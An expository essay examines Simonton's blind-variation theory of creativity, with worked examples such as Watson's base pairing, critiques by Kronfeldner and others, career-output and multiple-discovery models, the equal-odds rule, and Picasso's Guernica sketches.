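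On this account, blindness and surprise can differ, although Simonton treats them as the same quantity because both are high when v is low. Engineers never quite knew how the next improvement in computer chips would come about, but they were not surprised when it came. Astronomers were once certain that the Sun went round the Earth and later became equally certain of the reverse, a change that was very surprising but did not reduce their blindness. Blindness also differs from novelty. Fermat's Last Theorem was an old idea, but mathematicians remained blind about it until its proof in the 1990s, whereas a physicist can see at once that a new design for a perpetual motion machine will fail.

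The definitions disagree most about people who are confidently wrong. The astronomers had no knowledge of the correct theory's worth, so Simonton would call them completely blind. Tsao and colleagues would not, because the astronomers had no doubts. Simonton's definition works better for deciding whether people need to test their ideas, since someone who is sure of a falsehood needs a test as much as anyone. But uncertainty is easier to measure, because a researcher can ask people for a best guess and a margin of error.

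Tsao and colleagues also suggest that surprise may peak at a moderate level of blindness, because people who are nearly sure of an idea's value are rarely wrong, and people with no firm expectation have little to be surprised about. This would contradict Simonton's remark that "ignorance is bliss" for creativity. But their formula produces a peak only if people are more uncertain than their actual errors warrant. If their uncertainty matches their errors, average surprise rises with blindness and then levels off.

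### Exploration and elimination

How much testing a blind search takes depends partly on whether there is anything to find. Simonton calls a search "elimination" if the person knows that at least one candidate must work, and "exploration" if they don't. An archaeologist looking for an object that old documents place at the site is eliminating places to dig. A palaeontologist who hopes for fossils at an untried site is exploring, and may find nothing.

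Watson's search for the DNA base pairs was an elimination. In his slides *Creative Problem Solving as Campbellian BVSR* (2015), Simonton lists the four possibilities:

- each base pairs with its own kind
- adenine pairs with cytosine, and guanine with thymine
- adenine pairs with guanine, and cytosine with thymine
- adenine pairs with thymine, and guanine with cytosine

Only the last is right. If Watson had no reason to prefer any of them, p and v were both ¼ for each, and the creativity of the right one was ¾ × 1 × ¾, or about .56. If he had not known that one of them must work, v would have been 0 and creativity .75.

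If the person tries the four pairings in random order until one fits, the search is equally likely to take one, two, three or four tests, so the average is 2.5. (It falls to 2.25 if the person accepts the last pairing untested after the other three fail.) With k candidates, of which one works, the average is (k + 1)/2.

| Candidates (k) | Average tests until one fits | Creativity if one must work | Creativity if perhaps none works |
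|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | .25 | .50 |
| 3 | 2 | .44 | .67 |
| 4 | 2.5 | .56 | .75 |
| 5 | 3 | .64 | .80 |

The equal probabilities are an idealization, because Watson at first favoured pairing each base with its own kind. Each failed pairing also raises v for those that remain, from ¼ to ⅓, then ½, then 1. If the right pairing had come last, Watson would have known it was right before trying it. Its creativity would then be 0 if calculated from what he knew at that moment, and .56 from what he knew at the start. Simonton uses the starting values, which at least gives the discovery the same score wherever it comes in the sequence.

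Chargaff's measurements, which Watson did not use, raise a harder problem. Pairing each base with its own kind would not explain the equal amounts Chargaff found, and the second and third pairings would have made the wrong bases equal. Anyone who relied on Chargaff could therefore have gone straight to the fourth pairing, with v close to 1 and creativity close to 0. Under Simonton's formula, Watson scores as more creative because he ignored good evidence. This makes sense if c measures how much he learned from the test, but it is an odd measure of his creativity.

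A person who is exploring has no such list to work through. In a simple model of exploration, each trial has the same chance q of succeeding, whatever happened before, and the first success takes 1/q trials on average. If q is ¼, the average is four trials instead of Watson's 2.5, because a failure does not bring the person any closer to success. The search can also go on indefinitely. If q is .01, the average is 100 trials, but more than a third of searches will still have failed after 100. Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful cases "not a tenth" of an investigator's ideas come to anything, and Simonton infers from this that there are about ten experiments for each creative idea.

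A person exploring doesn't know q, which could be zero, so a long run of failures may mean that success is rare or impossible. In his worked examples of elimination, Simonton raises the probabilities of the remaining candidates after each failure so that they still add up to 1. He leaves them unchanged in exploration because the answer may not be among the candidates.

### The argument that creativity needs BVSR

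Simonton holds that if Campbell had defined creativity and blindness, he could have proved that one requires the other. The proof has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A creative idea surprises the person who has it.
2. An idea surprises a person only if they did not already know how useful it was.
3. A person who does not know how useful an idea is has to test it to find out.
4. Creativity therefore requires blind variation followed by selection.

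Premise 1 comes from the three-part definition of creativity, and premise 2 from defining surprise as 1 − v. Together they imply that an idea's creativity can never exceed 1 − v. An idea can therefore score above .5 only if v, the person's prior knowledge of its usefulness, was below .5. Premise 3 holds because no one can tell a stray success from a stray failure without testing them.

Simonton makes a similar argument about sets of ideas. The probabilities of rival ideas cannot add up to more than 1, so a person who is almost certain to produce a known solution has almost no chance of producing anything else. In a highly sighted set, therefore, only one idea is likely to occur, and that idea is uncreative.

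Simonton anticipates the suspicion that he included v to get this result, so he tries removing it from both formulas, which leaves creativity as (1 − p) × u and sightedness as p × u. For equally useful ideas, one still falls as the other rises. But that is true by definition, since one formula contains p and the other 1 − p. Simonton had to prove that the person needs to test the idea, and without v the formulas don't represent that need.

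The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because the argument requires a test but not many rival candidates. A person who has one idea, doubts it, tries it and finds that it works has satisfied all three premises. Simonton accepts that a lucky guess can end a search at once. The claim that creative people usually produce many failures is separate and needs evidence.

### Whether knowledge guides the ideas

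In 1998 Sternberg argued that creative variation is sighted. According to the philosopher Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, Sternberg drew on studies in which experts did better than novices on problems that call for some creativity. If knowledge did not influence which ideas occur to people, experts should be better only at judging ideas.

Simonton replies that critics such as Sternberg never defined "sighted". If they mean that experts produce solutions they know will work, he argues, those solutions are not creative. If they mean that experts don't waste time on ideas they know will fail, he agrees but calls the point trivial. It is not trivial, because knowledge can eliminate most of the testing and still leave the expert fairly blind. Suppose that one of 100 candidates works, and that an expert can rule out 90 of the others. The average number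 of tests falls from 50.5 to 5.5, even though v is only .1 for the ten candidates that remain.

The psychologist David Perkins, whom Simonton counts among those who developed Campbell's theory, published a commentary alongside Sternberg's. His later distinction between two kinds of problem helps show how far Sternberg's objection reaches. People can solve "reasonable" problems by working step by step towards the answer. "Unreasonable" problems give no such guidance, and Perkins writes that "one has to sneak up on them". Expertise can be enough to solve a reasonable problem, but it can take a person only part of the way on an unreasonable one. Simonton uses the distinction to argue that creativity belongs to unreasonable problems, though many real problems presumably have parts of both kinds.

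Kronfeldner makes the objection more precise with the case of August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him think of the ring, and he used the same knowledge to judge it. She calls this overlap "coupling". In biology, a mutation is undirected if its usefulness to the organism does not affect whether it occurs. By that standard, Kekulé's idea was not blind, even if he did not know whether it was right.

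She also argues that blindness in this sense has no degrees. Coupling can be strong or weak, but blindness means there is no coupling, just as a house can have more or fewer people in it but is either vacant or not. Simonton objects that real blindness has degrees, since a person with 20/200 vision is legally blind and others see better or worse than that. This is a point about English and doesn't answer her argument. He replies more convincingly that her definition comes from evolutionary biology, and a theory that no longer depends on Darwin need not use it. She also quotes a definition of directed mutation that requires a mutation to be more probable *because* it is fitter, and Simonton credits this definition with showing him how to measure sightedness.

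Kronfeldner had also anticipated a definition of blindness as lack of knowledge, and she thinks it makes the theory too easy to accept. If every idea counts as blind unless the person was certain of it, almost all new ideas are blind and few people would disagree, which is why she calls the debate "much ado about almost nothing". Simonton can answer that v at .1 is very different from v at .9, but then his claim is about how much people know, which the three premises cannot settle.

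A deeper difficulty is that v and coupling measure different things. Kekulé may have had little idea whether the ring was right, while his knowledge still made it far more likely to occur to him than most of the wrong answers. In that case he needed a test, as Simonton says, even though his ideas were guided, as Kronfeldner says. Simonton's account of v is unclear on this point. *Creative Thoughts as Acts of Free Will* considers a gambler who always calls heads and happens to be betting on a coin weighted towards heads. Simonton says she is merely lucky, provided she has no knowledge of the bias, "whether conscious or unconscious".

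If unconscious knowledge counts towards v, Kekulé's v was higher than he could have reported, and his surprise at being right would not show that it was low, which undermines premise 2. If only conscious knowledge counts, surprise is good evidence of a low v, but a low v no longer shows that the ideas arose without guidance. The argument would then show that creative people need to test their ideas, but not how well they generate them.

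Campbell thought that the knowledge that guides people came from earlier trial and error. Kronfeldner agrees that Kekulé's knowledge of benzene came from earlier guessing and testing, and this may well be true of chemistry as a whole. But it doesn't make Kekulé's own step any blinder, because knowledge gained by trial and error can still guide the person who later uses it.

The psychologists Arne Dietrich and Hilde Haider proposed a theory of creativity in the brain in 2015. They kept the idea that thought works by variation and selection, but held that the variation is partly sighted because people can simulate the result of an action before taking it. According to Simonton, they rejected BVSR only because they had accepted Kronfeldner's view that blindness is all or nothing. He thinks their account would fit easily into his theory if blindness were treated as a matter of degree.

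He is probably right, but their mechanism shows how hard it is to separate generation from selection. When a designer pictures a chair collapsing and changes the legs, she may be testing one idea or generating the next. Simonton counts such mental tests as selection, which makes the process look blind, but it looks guided if they count as part of generation. Kronfeldner's treatment of Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin raises the same problem. Fleming was not looking for penicillin, but she argues that his knowledge still guided his hypothesis if recognizing the mould's importance was part of forming it. If recognition was part of selection, the hypothesis may have been blind.

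### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

Simonton concedes that the theory can look like a tautology, because premises 1 and 2 come from his definitions. In *Creative Problem Solving as Campbellian BVSR*, he admits that the link between BVSR and creativity "cannot be disproved empirically". He adds that researchers can still investigate which mental processes, personalities and surroundings produce ideas that are improbable, useful and surprising. Such studies would take the link for granted, however.

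In another set of slides, *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), he presents BVSR as both a philosophical proposition and a psychological hypothesis, and argues that each supports the other. If the proposition is true by definition, it is hard to see how, because experiments cannot make it any truer and it cannot predict their results.

Campbell's original claim had more content, because it could be false. A defender of the claim, quoted in Cziko's *Without Miracles*, says that it is "clearly not analytic", meaning not true by definition, because one can imagine worlds in which knowledge grows in other ways. People might gain it through prayer or "omniscient meditative states". They might also absorb it passively from experience, which is how many English-speaking philosophers thought people do learn. Campbell and Popper were arguing against that view.

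The same defence does not work for Simonton's version. If people could pray for solutions and know that each one was correct as soon as it arrived, knowledge would grow without blind variation, and Campbell's theory would be false. Simonton's would still hold, because v would be 1 for every solution and none would count as creative. His definitions make the theory harder to refute but also less informative.

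Simonton grants that anyone can reject the argument by rejecting his definition of creativity. Many psychologists require only that a creative idea be original and useful, and for them premise 1 is a factual claim that could be false. Simonton would then have to show that people can rarely foresee the success of their improbable but useful ideas.

### The expert who foresees success

Suppose an engineer has an idea that was unlikely to occur to her (p = .05) and does nearly everything it needs to (u = .9). She is almost sure immediately that it will work, and she is right (v = .9). Its creativity score is .95 × .9 × .1, or about .09. If a colleague has the same idea but little sense of whether it will work (v = .1), the score is .77. If only originality and usefulness counted, both would score about .86. If the engineer's idea is creative, creativity doesn't always need much blindness.

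The engineer's idea has been harder for Simonton to reconcile with his theory since he changed his definition of blindness. The idea was so improbable that its sightedness, s, is only .04. His older measure of blindness, 1 − s, would make it 96 per cent blind and so no exception to the theory. His new definition uses v alone, and by that measure the idea is hardly blind.

Simonton replies that a rational person who knew the idea was excellent would have thought of it first. The version of his simulation that assumes rational people requires p to be at least u × v. For the engineer, u × v is .81, so the creativity of her idea would fall to .02 at most, making it close to a habit.

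This is convincing for ideas that a person already has, such as a patient's knowledge that his pills work, but much less so for new ones, because nobody can act on what they would know about an idea before it occurs to them. In a well-known story, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss was asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100. He noticed that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and so on for 50 pairs, which gives 5,050. Few people think of this, and it is not irrational to have missed it, even though anyone who does think of it can see straight away that it works.

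Tsao and colleagues call Gauss's trick "overlooked low-hanging fruit", useful but not creative, because it does little to change what people believe. They put Archimedes's idea in the bath in the same category. Once he thought of measuring the crown by the water it displaced, someone with his knowledge could see that it would work. But Simonton uses the same story as his example of maximum creativity, with v at 0.

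They can disagree so completely because Archimedes could be surprised both that he had the idea and that it worked. Tsao and colleagues call the surprise of having an idea "prior surprise" and connect it with a low p. Premise 1 is plausible if it includes this kind of surprise, since creative ideas often seem to come from nowhere. But premise 2 is true only of surprise at how useful the idea turned out to be. Gauss could have been very surprised to have his idea without ever doubting it.

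Some creative ideas seem to need very little selection. Anyone who writes out Gauss's pairs can see that they all make 101, whereas Edison had to test hundreds of filaments because he couldn't tell from looking at a material how long it would glow. Simonton could answer that Gauss did test the trick, in the instant it took him to see that it worked. But if that counts as a test, every new idea is blind until the person has had a moment to look at it. Then v would be 0 for all of them, and the theory could no longer distinguish Gauss from Edison.

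## Chance combination as a model of careers and simultaneous discoveries

Long before he wrote his definitions, Simonton used historical records to try to find out how blind creative people are in practice, which definitions cannot show. He assumed that ideas combine by chance, worked out what careers and discoveries would look like if they did, and compared these predictions with what creators had produced. He was mainly interested in how a person's output rises and falls over a career and how often several people independently make the same discovery.

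### From a stock of combinations to finished works

Simonton published the career model in 1984 and extended it in a 1997 article, which Hambrick (1998) summarizes. The model assumes that a person has enough material in their head to form N combinations. Only a fraction s of these are workable, so the person's "initial creative potential" is m = sN. At any point in a career, each workable combination is still unused (x), an idea waiting for development, perhaps in a notebook (y), or part of a finished work (z), so x + y + z = m.

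Two rates move the combinations along. The ideation rate, a, is the share of the unused stock that turns into ideas each year. The elaboration rate, b, is the share of waiting ideas that the person finishes each year. After t years of the career,

x = m e^(−at)

y = [am/(b − a)](e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

and yearly output is b times y, or

output = [abm/(b − a)](e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

Output starts at zero because a person begins a career with no ideas to finish. It rises while new ideas arrive faster than the person finishes them, and falls once the shrinking stock supplies ideas more slowly than the person finishes them. Output peaks when ideas arrive as fast as the person finishes them, at t = ln(b/a)/(b − a).

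With a = .04 and b = .05, the peak comes at ln(1.25)/.01, or a little over 22 years. For a person with 100 workable combinations, the career looks like this:

| Career year | Unused | Waiting | Finished | Output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 67 | 26 | 7 | 1.28 |
| 22 | 41 | 33 | 26 | 1.64 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 | 53 | 1.33 |
| 60 | 9 | 16 | 75 | .82 |

Output declines gradually, and the person still has unused combinations after 60 years. According to UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life?*, a news item about the model, older people produce at about half their peak rate but faster than in their first decade of work. In the numbers above, output in year 60 is likewise half the peak and slightly more than the average of .75 a year over the first ten years.

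The model measures time from the start of a career, so someone who takes up painting at 40 should peak later in life than someone who began at 20. The formula for the timing of the peak does not include m, the size of the stock, so a person with twice the potential produces twice as much every year but peaks at the same point in their career.

Simonton also used m to explain why a few people produce most of the work. According to Hambrick, the most productive tenth of contributors in a typical field produce half of its output, while the least productive half produce only 15 per cent. Simonton assumes that the amount of material people have follows a bell curve, but that the number of combinations grows much faster than the material. Ten elements can form 1,024 subsets and eleven can form 2,048, so someone with slightly more material can form many more combinations.

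### Poets, historians and the fit to the records

The differences between fields roughly fit the model. Poets peak early, historians and philosophers peak late, and those who peak late also decline less. Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that, in a sample of 420 writers from Western, Near Eastern and Far Eastern literatures, poets produced their work at a younger age than prose writers in all three traditions. His explanation is that people combine elements and work out the combinations faster when the elements are few and abstract than when they are many and complex. Doubling the two rates, a and b, in the example above moves the peak from year 22 to year 11 and makes the later decline much steeper.

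In 1989 Simonton fitted the equation to other researchers' published tables of output by age and estimated a and b for each field. From these he calculated the expected peak and a "creative half-life", the time it takes to use up half the stock (about 17 years if a is .04). The estimates have to come from averages over many people, since divorce, illness and children make any single career irregular. But if the average at age 70 includes people who died at 50, it falls even if nobody slowed down. Simonton therefore recommends using only people who lived long enough, or only the years when everyone in the sample was alive.

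A close fit to such curves is weak evidence for the model, because many equations rise and then fall. Simonton acknowledges that an ordinary polynomial can also fit the data. He replies that a polynomial's coefficients mean nothing, whereas a and b describe steps in the creative process.

Swapping a and b in the formula leaves the output curve unchanged, so the curve cannot show which rate belongs to which step. A writer who has ideas slowly and finishes them quickly would produce the same record as one who has ideas quickly and finishes them slowly. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many unfinished ideas each writer had at different times. Pharmacologists have the same problem when they use an equation of this form to describe how the body absorbs and clears a drug, and the equation's success there is not evidence about how people think.

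Simonton's predictions about career landmarks test the model better. If potential and starting age are independent, people with a high lifetime output should make their first important contribution earlier and their last one later, but the year of their highest output should be unrelated to their total output. The best contribution should tend to come when output is highest. Simonton reports that eight such hypotheses held in a sample of 2,026 scientists and inventors, and that a study of 120 classical composers found the positive, negative and null relationships he expected.

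The results for first and last contributions would follow from almost any model in which some people keep producing more than others, since someone who buys more lottery tickets a year will usually win sooner. The null result and a prediction about how productivity persists are more distinctive. If early success encourages people to go on, their output in their twenties should predict their output in their thirties well and in their fifties less well, whereas if a fixed potential causes the differences, the correlation should be about equally strong over any interval. Testing this would show whether productive people differ from the start, but not whether they produce their ideas blindly.

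Chance plays a smaller part in the model than its name suggests. The equation contains no random quantity and would still hold if a person deliberately used up 4 per cent of the stock each year. Simonton brings in blindness as an assumption about quality, which the output curve doesn't describe. He reasons that creators can't tell which combinations will succeed, so they can't use the best ones first, and good and bad works should be scattered through a career.

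### Many people trying, few succeeding

Multiple discoveries, or "multiples", are discoveries that two or more people make independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them. Sociologists have usually explained multiples by the state of the field, often called the zeitgeist, an idea that several scholars reached independently. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, somebody will solve it, and often several people will.

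Simonton took up a different explanation, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had suggested. Suppose that 80 researchers are looking for the same thing and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. On average 0.8 of them succeed. Sometimes nobody does, usually at most one does, and occasionally two or three do. When many people try and each rarely succeeds, the number of successes follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k discoverers is

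P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

where μ is the average number. The ratio of triple to double discoveries is then μ/3, so a mean of 0.8 predicts about 27 triples for every 100 doubles.

The sociologist Robert Merton later sorted 264 multiples by the number of discoverers, and Simonton analysed a collection of 579 in 1979. The table compares their counts with the counts expected from a mean of 0.8 in collections of those sizes.

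| Discoverers | Poisson probability | Expected of 264 | Merton's count | Expected of 579 | Simonton's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.9% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 35.9% | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 14.4% | 199 | 179 | 435 | 449 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 53 | 51 | 116 | 104 |
| 4 | .8% | 11 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| 5 | .1% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 or more | below .1% | below 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The model predicts a ratio of triples to doubles of .27, and the ratio is .28 in Merton's data and .23 in Simonton's. Simonton reported in 1978 that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in those of Ogburn and Thomas. This close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation is the drop from many doubles to few larger multiples. Merton's data also include eleven discoveries with six or more discoverers, while the model predicts none.

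The counts do rule out a strong version of the zeitgeist theory, in which a discovery is almost inevitable once its time has come. If ten people were working on each problem and each had an even chance of solving it, hardly any discovery would be missed, and triples would be nearly three times as common as doubles, which is not true of any collection.

### How much the state of the field explains

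Simonton also concluded from this model that many possible discoveries are never made. With a mean of 0.8, the model predicts that 45 per cent of them never are. He called these "nulltons" and inferred that scientific progress depends largely on luck, since neither great genius nor the course of history guarantees a discovery.

No list can include a discovery that nobody made, so this figure depends entirely on the model. The Poisson calculation gives every discovery the same mean, but some are surely more likely to be made than others. If the means follow an exponential distribution, with low ones more common than high ones, the number of multiples falls by a constant factor with each additional discoverer. With a factor of .27, the expected counts for Merton's collection are 193 doubles, 52 triples, 14 quadruples, 4 quintuples and 1 larger multiple. These are closer to his actual counts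 than the single-mean predictions are, and they imply that 73 per cent of possible discoveries are never made. Simonton's own simulations had the same difficulty. In 1986 he compared six chance models, adding complications such as researchers hearing of one another's results, and the models gave similar results for multiples but different results for nulltons (discoveries that nobody makes).

The lists are also incomplete. Simonton suspected that historians miss many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If Merton's list included only half of the doubles but all of the triples, the true ratio of triples to doubles would be about .14 and the mean about .43.

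A rival model from Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner gave communication a larger role. Once someone announces a discovery, others stop looking for it, so each success should make further ones less likely. In his reply, Simonton calculated that one success instead made others slightly more likely in all three collections. He took this as evidence against the zeitgeist theory. But a table of counts can't show whether one success made others more likely or some discoveries were riper than others, as the zeitgeist theory would predict.

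Chance and the state of the field are compatible explanations. The field determines which discoveries are within reach and how many people are trying, and these largely set the mean number of people who make each discovery. Luck determines who succeeds and whether anyone does. Simonton's 1979 study, which also covered 789 scientists and inventors, reached a similar view. It found the most support for chance, then for the zeitgeist, and combined them with individual genius in one account. On this account, eminent scientists take part in more multiples largely because they attempt more.

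He later wrote that multiple discoveries "cannot be understood from the standpoint of the individual alone". This also limits what we can learn about individuals from them. The calculation requires only that each researcher have a small probability of success, which could be due to blind guessing, a lack of funds, or a colleague who never mentioned the right article. In 1898 Ladislaus Bortkiewicz showed that deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army followed the same distribution, but that does not mean the horses kicked at random.

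### The equal-odds rule

If the equal-odds rule holds, someone who writes twice as many pieces should have twice as many successes and failures. Within a career, the most productive years should contain the most masterpieces and the most forgotten works, while the share of successes stays about the same.

In 1977, Simonton found the first signs that the share of a creator's work that succeeds stays constant over a career. He divided the lives of ten classical composers into five-year periods and sorted their works and themes into major and minor ones by how often reference works cited them. The number of major works rose and fell with the total number of works. In 1985, he tested the idea against three alternatives, using ten psychologists who had won a major award for research. The share of highly cited publications should rise over a career if expertise matters most, fall if youthful enthusiasm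 matters most, and rise and then fall if there is a best age. Simonton concluded that the share stayed constant, and presented this as support for Campbell's theory.

With only ten careers, a correlation has to exceed about .63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate trend could easily go unnoticed. Small samples therefore tend to favour claims that there is no trend, such as the claim of constancy.

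Simonton counts two later studies of music among those that challenged the rule, Aaron Kozbelt's of classical composers (2008) and Richard Hass and Robert Weisberg's of two American songwriters (2009). Two of Simonton's own results do not fit constant odds very well either. In a study of 1,919 works by 172 composers, he found that "swan songs," pieces from the end of a composer's life, were shorter and less original in melody but more popular and more highly regarded, even after he allowed for the composer's age and total output. In *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise* (2000), he examined 911 operas by 59 composers and found that an opera's success did not simply rise with the composer's experience. Experience with other kinds of music seemed to help, while too much specialization seemed to hurt.

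A second analysis of the same operas found that the composer's identity alone explained almost half of the differences in success. This is consistent with the rule, which allows success rates to differ between people as long as prolific people have no better or worse a rate than others. But it means that an opera's success depends on a great deal besides luck.

### Quantity, quality and constant odds

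Much of the evidence cited for the rule supports only a weaker claim, that people who produce more also have more successes. Hambrick puts the correlation between quantity and quality at .5 to .7, so differences in quantity account for about a quarter to a half of the variation in quality. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a person's successes are counted in their total output.

A strong correlation is also possible when success rates are very unequal. Suppose that three composers write 10, 40 and 160 pieces and have 5, 10 and 20 successes. The correlation between output and successes is .99, yet the success rate falls from one in two to one in eight. Simonton had assumed that a correlation between quantity and quality was equivalent to a constant success rate. He now accepts that Boris Forthmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that it is not, and mentions diminishing returns as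 one way the correlation could hold without a constant rate.

*Scientific Creativity*, which he published the same year, keeps the weaker claim that quality should correlate with quantity, both between scientists and within a career. But it also says that scientists who want more creative ideas must risk "proportionately more non-creative ideas", which, taken literally, again implies constant odds.

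### Where the best work falls

Large publication databases have let researchers test the rule within careers on a much larger scale. In 2016 the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and colleagues put the papers of 2,887 physicists with long careers in chronological order and identified each physicist's most cited paper. It was about as likely to be the first paper as the last or any in between. They called this the random-impact rule. Scientists tend to publish their best-known paper fairly early because they publish more papers then. If a physicist writes 30 papers in one decade and 10 in the next, the earlier decade has three times the chance of containing the best one.

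The same researchers found lasting differences between scientists. In their model, a paper's impact is luck multiplied by Q, a number that belongs to the scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. With the same luck, a scientist with a higher Q writes a paper with more impact. A scientist's best paper therefore falls at a random place among their papers, but scientists with a high Q are more likely to write the best papers overall.

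Young (2023), a writer on learning, finds such results surprising because they seem to rule out both growing expertise and youthful genius, and he concludes that how much a person produces matters most. This is sensible advice, but success also depends on Q. The random position of the best paper also doesn't rule out growing expertise. Scientists may become more skilled while their problems become harder or newer methods overtake theirs, and these changes could cancel out, leaving their success rate constant.

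Citation counts may also obscure changes in the kind of work people do. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time* describes a study of more than 12 million scientists from 1960 to 2020 that distinguishes creativity that connects existing ideas in new ways from creativity that overturns them. The researchers argue that answering the old question of whether creativity declines with age requires this distinction. Counts of highly cited papers don't capture it, because papers of either kind can be highly cited.

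### Hot streaks

A creator's successes cluster more than they would if every work were an independent draw. In 2018 Lu Liu and colleagues studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists, measuring success by auction prices, audience ratings and citations. Each person's best work could come anywhere in the sequence, as Sinatra's group had found, but the second-best work came close to it much more often than it would if the order of works were shuffled. Most people had at least one hot streak, typically lasting a few years, and they did not produce more than usual during it.

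These findings are easy to reconcile. A scientist might have 40 papers, 8 of them highly cited, with six of those eight in a run of ten. The success rate would then be 60 per cent during the run and about 7 per cent outside it. If the run can begin at any point in a career, the best paper can fall almost anywhere, and the average over thousands of such careers will look flat even though each one contains a run of successes.

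Hot streaks are a serious problem for the rule that each work is a fresh draw at constant odds, but they fit the two-step theory better. In a later study, Liu and colleagues found that people tended to explore a wide range of styles or topics before a streak and focus on a narrower range once it began. Neither exploration nor focus alone was linked to a streak. This sequence resembles variation followed by selection over several years. It also means that works late in a streak build on what the person has just learned to do well, so they are more guided than works from before the streak.

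### Why Simonton stopped using the rule as a test

In his 2022 article, Simonton still calls the rule worth studying, but says that using it to test Campbell's theory "would not be fair to Campbell", mainly because a finished work combines many thoughts. A symphony, for example, contains some ideas that are much better than others, and all of them have already survived the composer's own selection. The public then judges the whole, often by standards the composer doesn't share. Campbell also didn't claim that the odds are constant for individual thoughts, and Simonton sees no obvious reason why they should be.

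Selection alone can make the success rate of finished works an unreliable measure of how blindly the ideas were generated. Suppose one composer's ideas are good 10 per cent of the time, and the composer keeps 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad. Another composer's ideas are good 30 per cent of the time, but this composer is a more lenient judge and keeps 80 per cent of the good ones and 39 per cent of the bad. In both cases about 47 per cent of the ideas kept are good, so nobody could tell from the finished works that the second composer's ideas were three times as likely to be good.

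Simonton has not applied this objection consistently. In the same article he writes that mathematical models based on BVSR do "an excellent job" of predicting career trajectories and multiple discoveries, and he cites the 1997 model. But that model also counts finished works in place of ideas, assuming that each work contains about the same number of ideas, and it relies on the equal-odds rule to predict when the best work will come. If finished works are the wrong unit for testing the rule, they are also wrong for testing the career model. Simonton acknowledged the model's limits in 1997, when he warned that cognitive psychologists who hoped it would reveal the precise processes behind creativity would be "severely disappointed".

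### What a chance model can show about thought

In another article, Simonton used evidence from scientists' careers and communities to argue that scientific creativity is "constrained stochastic behavior", which can be modelled accurately as a nearly random process of combination. This may be true of the behaviour without explaining how the ideas arise. Insurance companies predict car accidents very well from chance models, although every accident has causes and some drivers are much more careful than others. A chance model works when many small influences, unknown to the researcher, don't all push in the same direction. Its success therefore doesn't show that creators are blind in Simonton's sense, which concerns what the creator doesn't know.

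Either kind of ignorance can occur without the other. A composer might know that a piece is weak and publish it for the money, which would add an apparently random failure to the record. Conversely, an observer who knew the order of a systematic search could predict each step, no matter how blind the searcher was.

The career data count against one kind of foresight, the ability to predict which ideas other people will admire. Creators who had it would presumably develop those ideas first and leave out most of the failures, so their best work would tend to come early. The random position of the best paper in a career suggests that scientists either can't do this or don't. But other people's reactions depend on fashion, rivals and timing as well as merit, so a scientist may fail to predict them and still know that an idea will work. A mathematician can be certain that a proof is correct and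 have no idea whether anyone will cite it. Such a proof would look like a lucky draw in a database, although v, the mathematician's prior knowledge that the idea would work, might have been close to 1.

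## Sketches, notebooks and experiments as tests of the theory

A list of finished works leaves out nearly everything the creator tried and rejected. Sketches and notebooks preserve some of it, and in laboratory tasks psychologists can record people's ideas one at a time as they occur. This evidence is closer to what Campbell meant by thought trials, and Simonton's revised theory makes predictions about it.

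### What a blind search should look like

Suppose people can't tell beforehand which of their ideas will work. Simonton expects a record of their attempts to have three features:

- Most of the ideas turn out to be useless or nearly so, which he calls superfluity.
- Later ideas are no better on the whole than earlier ones. Their usefulness is "nonmonotonic", meaning that it goes up and down unpredictably.
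- People sometimes return to an idea they had set aside, because nothing they tried afterwards was better. He calls this backtracking.

When successive ideas show no trend in quality, the best one may come early, so creators may backtrack to it. Simonton thinks backtracking is especially likely when people hope for something better but settle for something good enough.

Routine methods look different. To find the square root of 2, a person can start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly average the guess with 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each result is closer than the last, so there is no reason to go back to an earlier one.

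Simonton says the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people typically got their best ideas on the first try. It could still be true of everyday creativity, which psychologists would have to test separately. A single poet who wrote a masterpiece in one flash of inspiration would not refute the theory, so Simonton asks for a large, representative sample of well-documented cases.

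The prediction that ideas won't steadily improve needs a qualification, because people usually stop looking once they succeed. If someone tries four ideas and only the last one works, the correlation between the order of the ideas and their usefulness is .77, even if the search was completely blind. Researchers therefore have to leave out the final success or correct for it.

Simonton goes further and says that a creative episode necessarily involves BVSR if it has many useless ideas or if the ideas show no trend in usefulness. That doesn't follow, because although blindness would produce these patterns, other ways of working might too. Much of the argument about Picasso has been over whether they did in his case.

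### Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*

Picasso painted *Guernica* in 1937, after German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of that name. Rudolf Arnheim, a psychologist of art, published Picasso's sketches for the painting with photographs of the canvas in progress. His publisher calls the set the complete visual record of the painting's creation, which few other masterpieces have.

Simonton's 2007 study used 45 numbered and dated sketches by Picasso. As Gabora describes it, he separated them into 79 images of single figures and asked participants to order these by progress towards the finished painting. The participants agreed closely, with a composite score of .85, and the progress they saw was not steady. Simonton had already pointed out experiments that Picasso abandoned, such as a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Picasso kept the mother and child in the painting but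 dropped the ladder.

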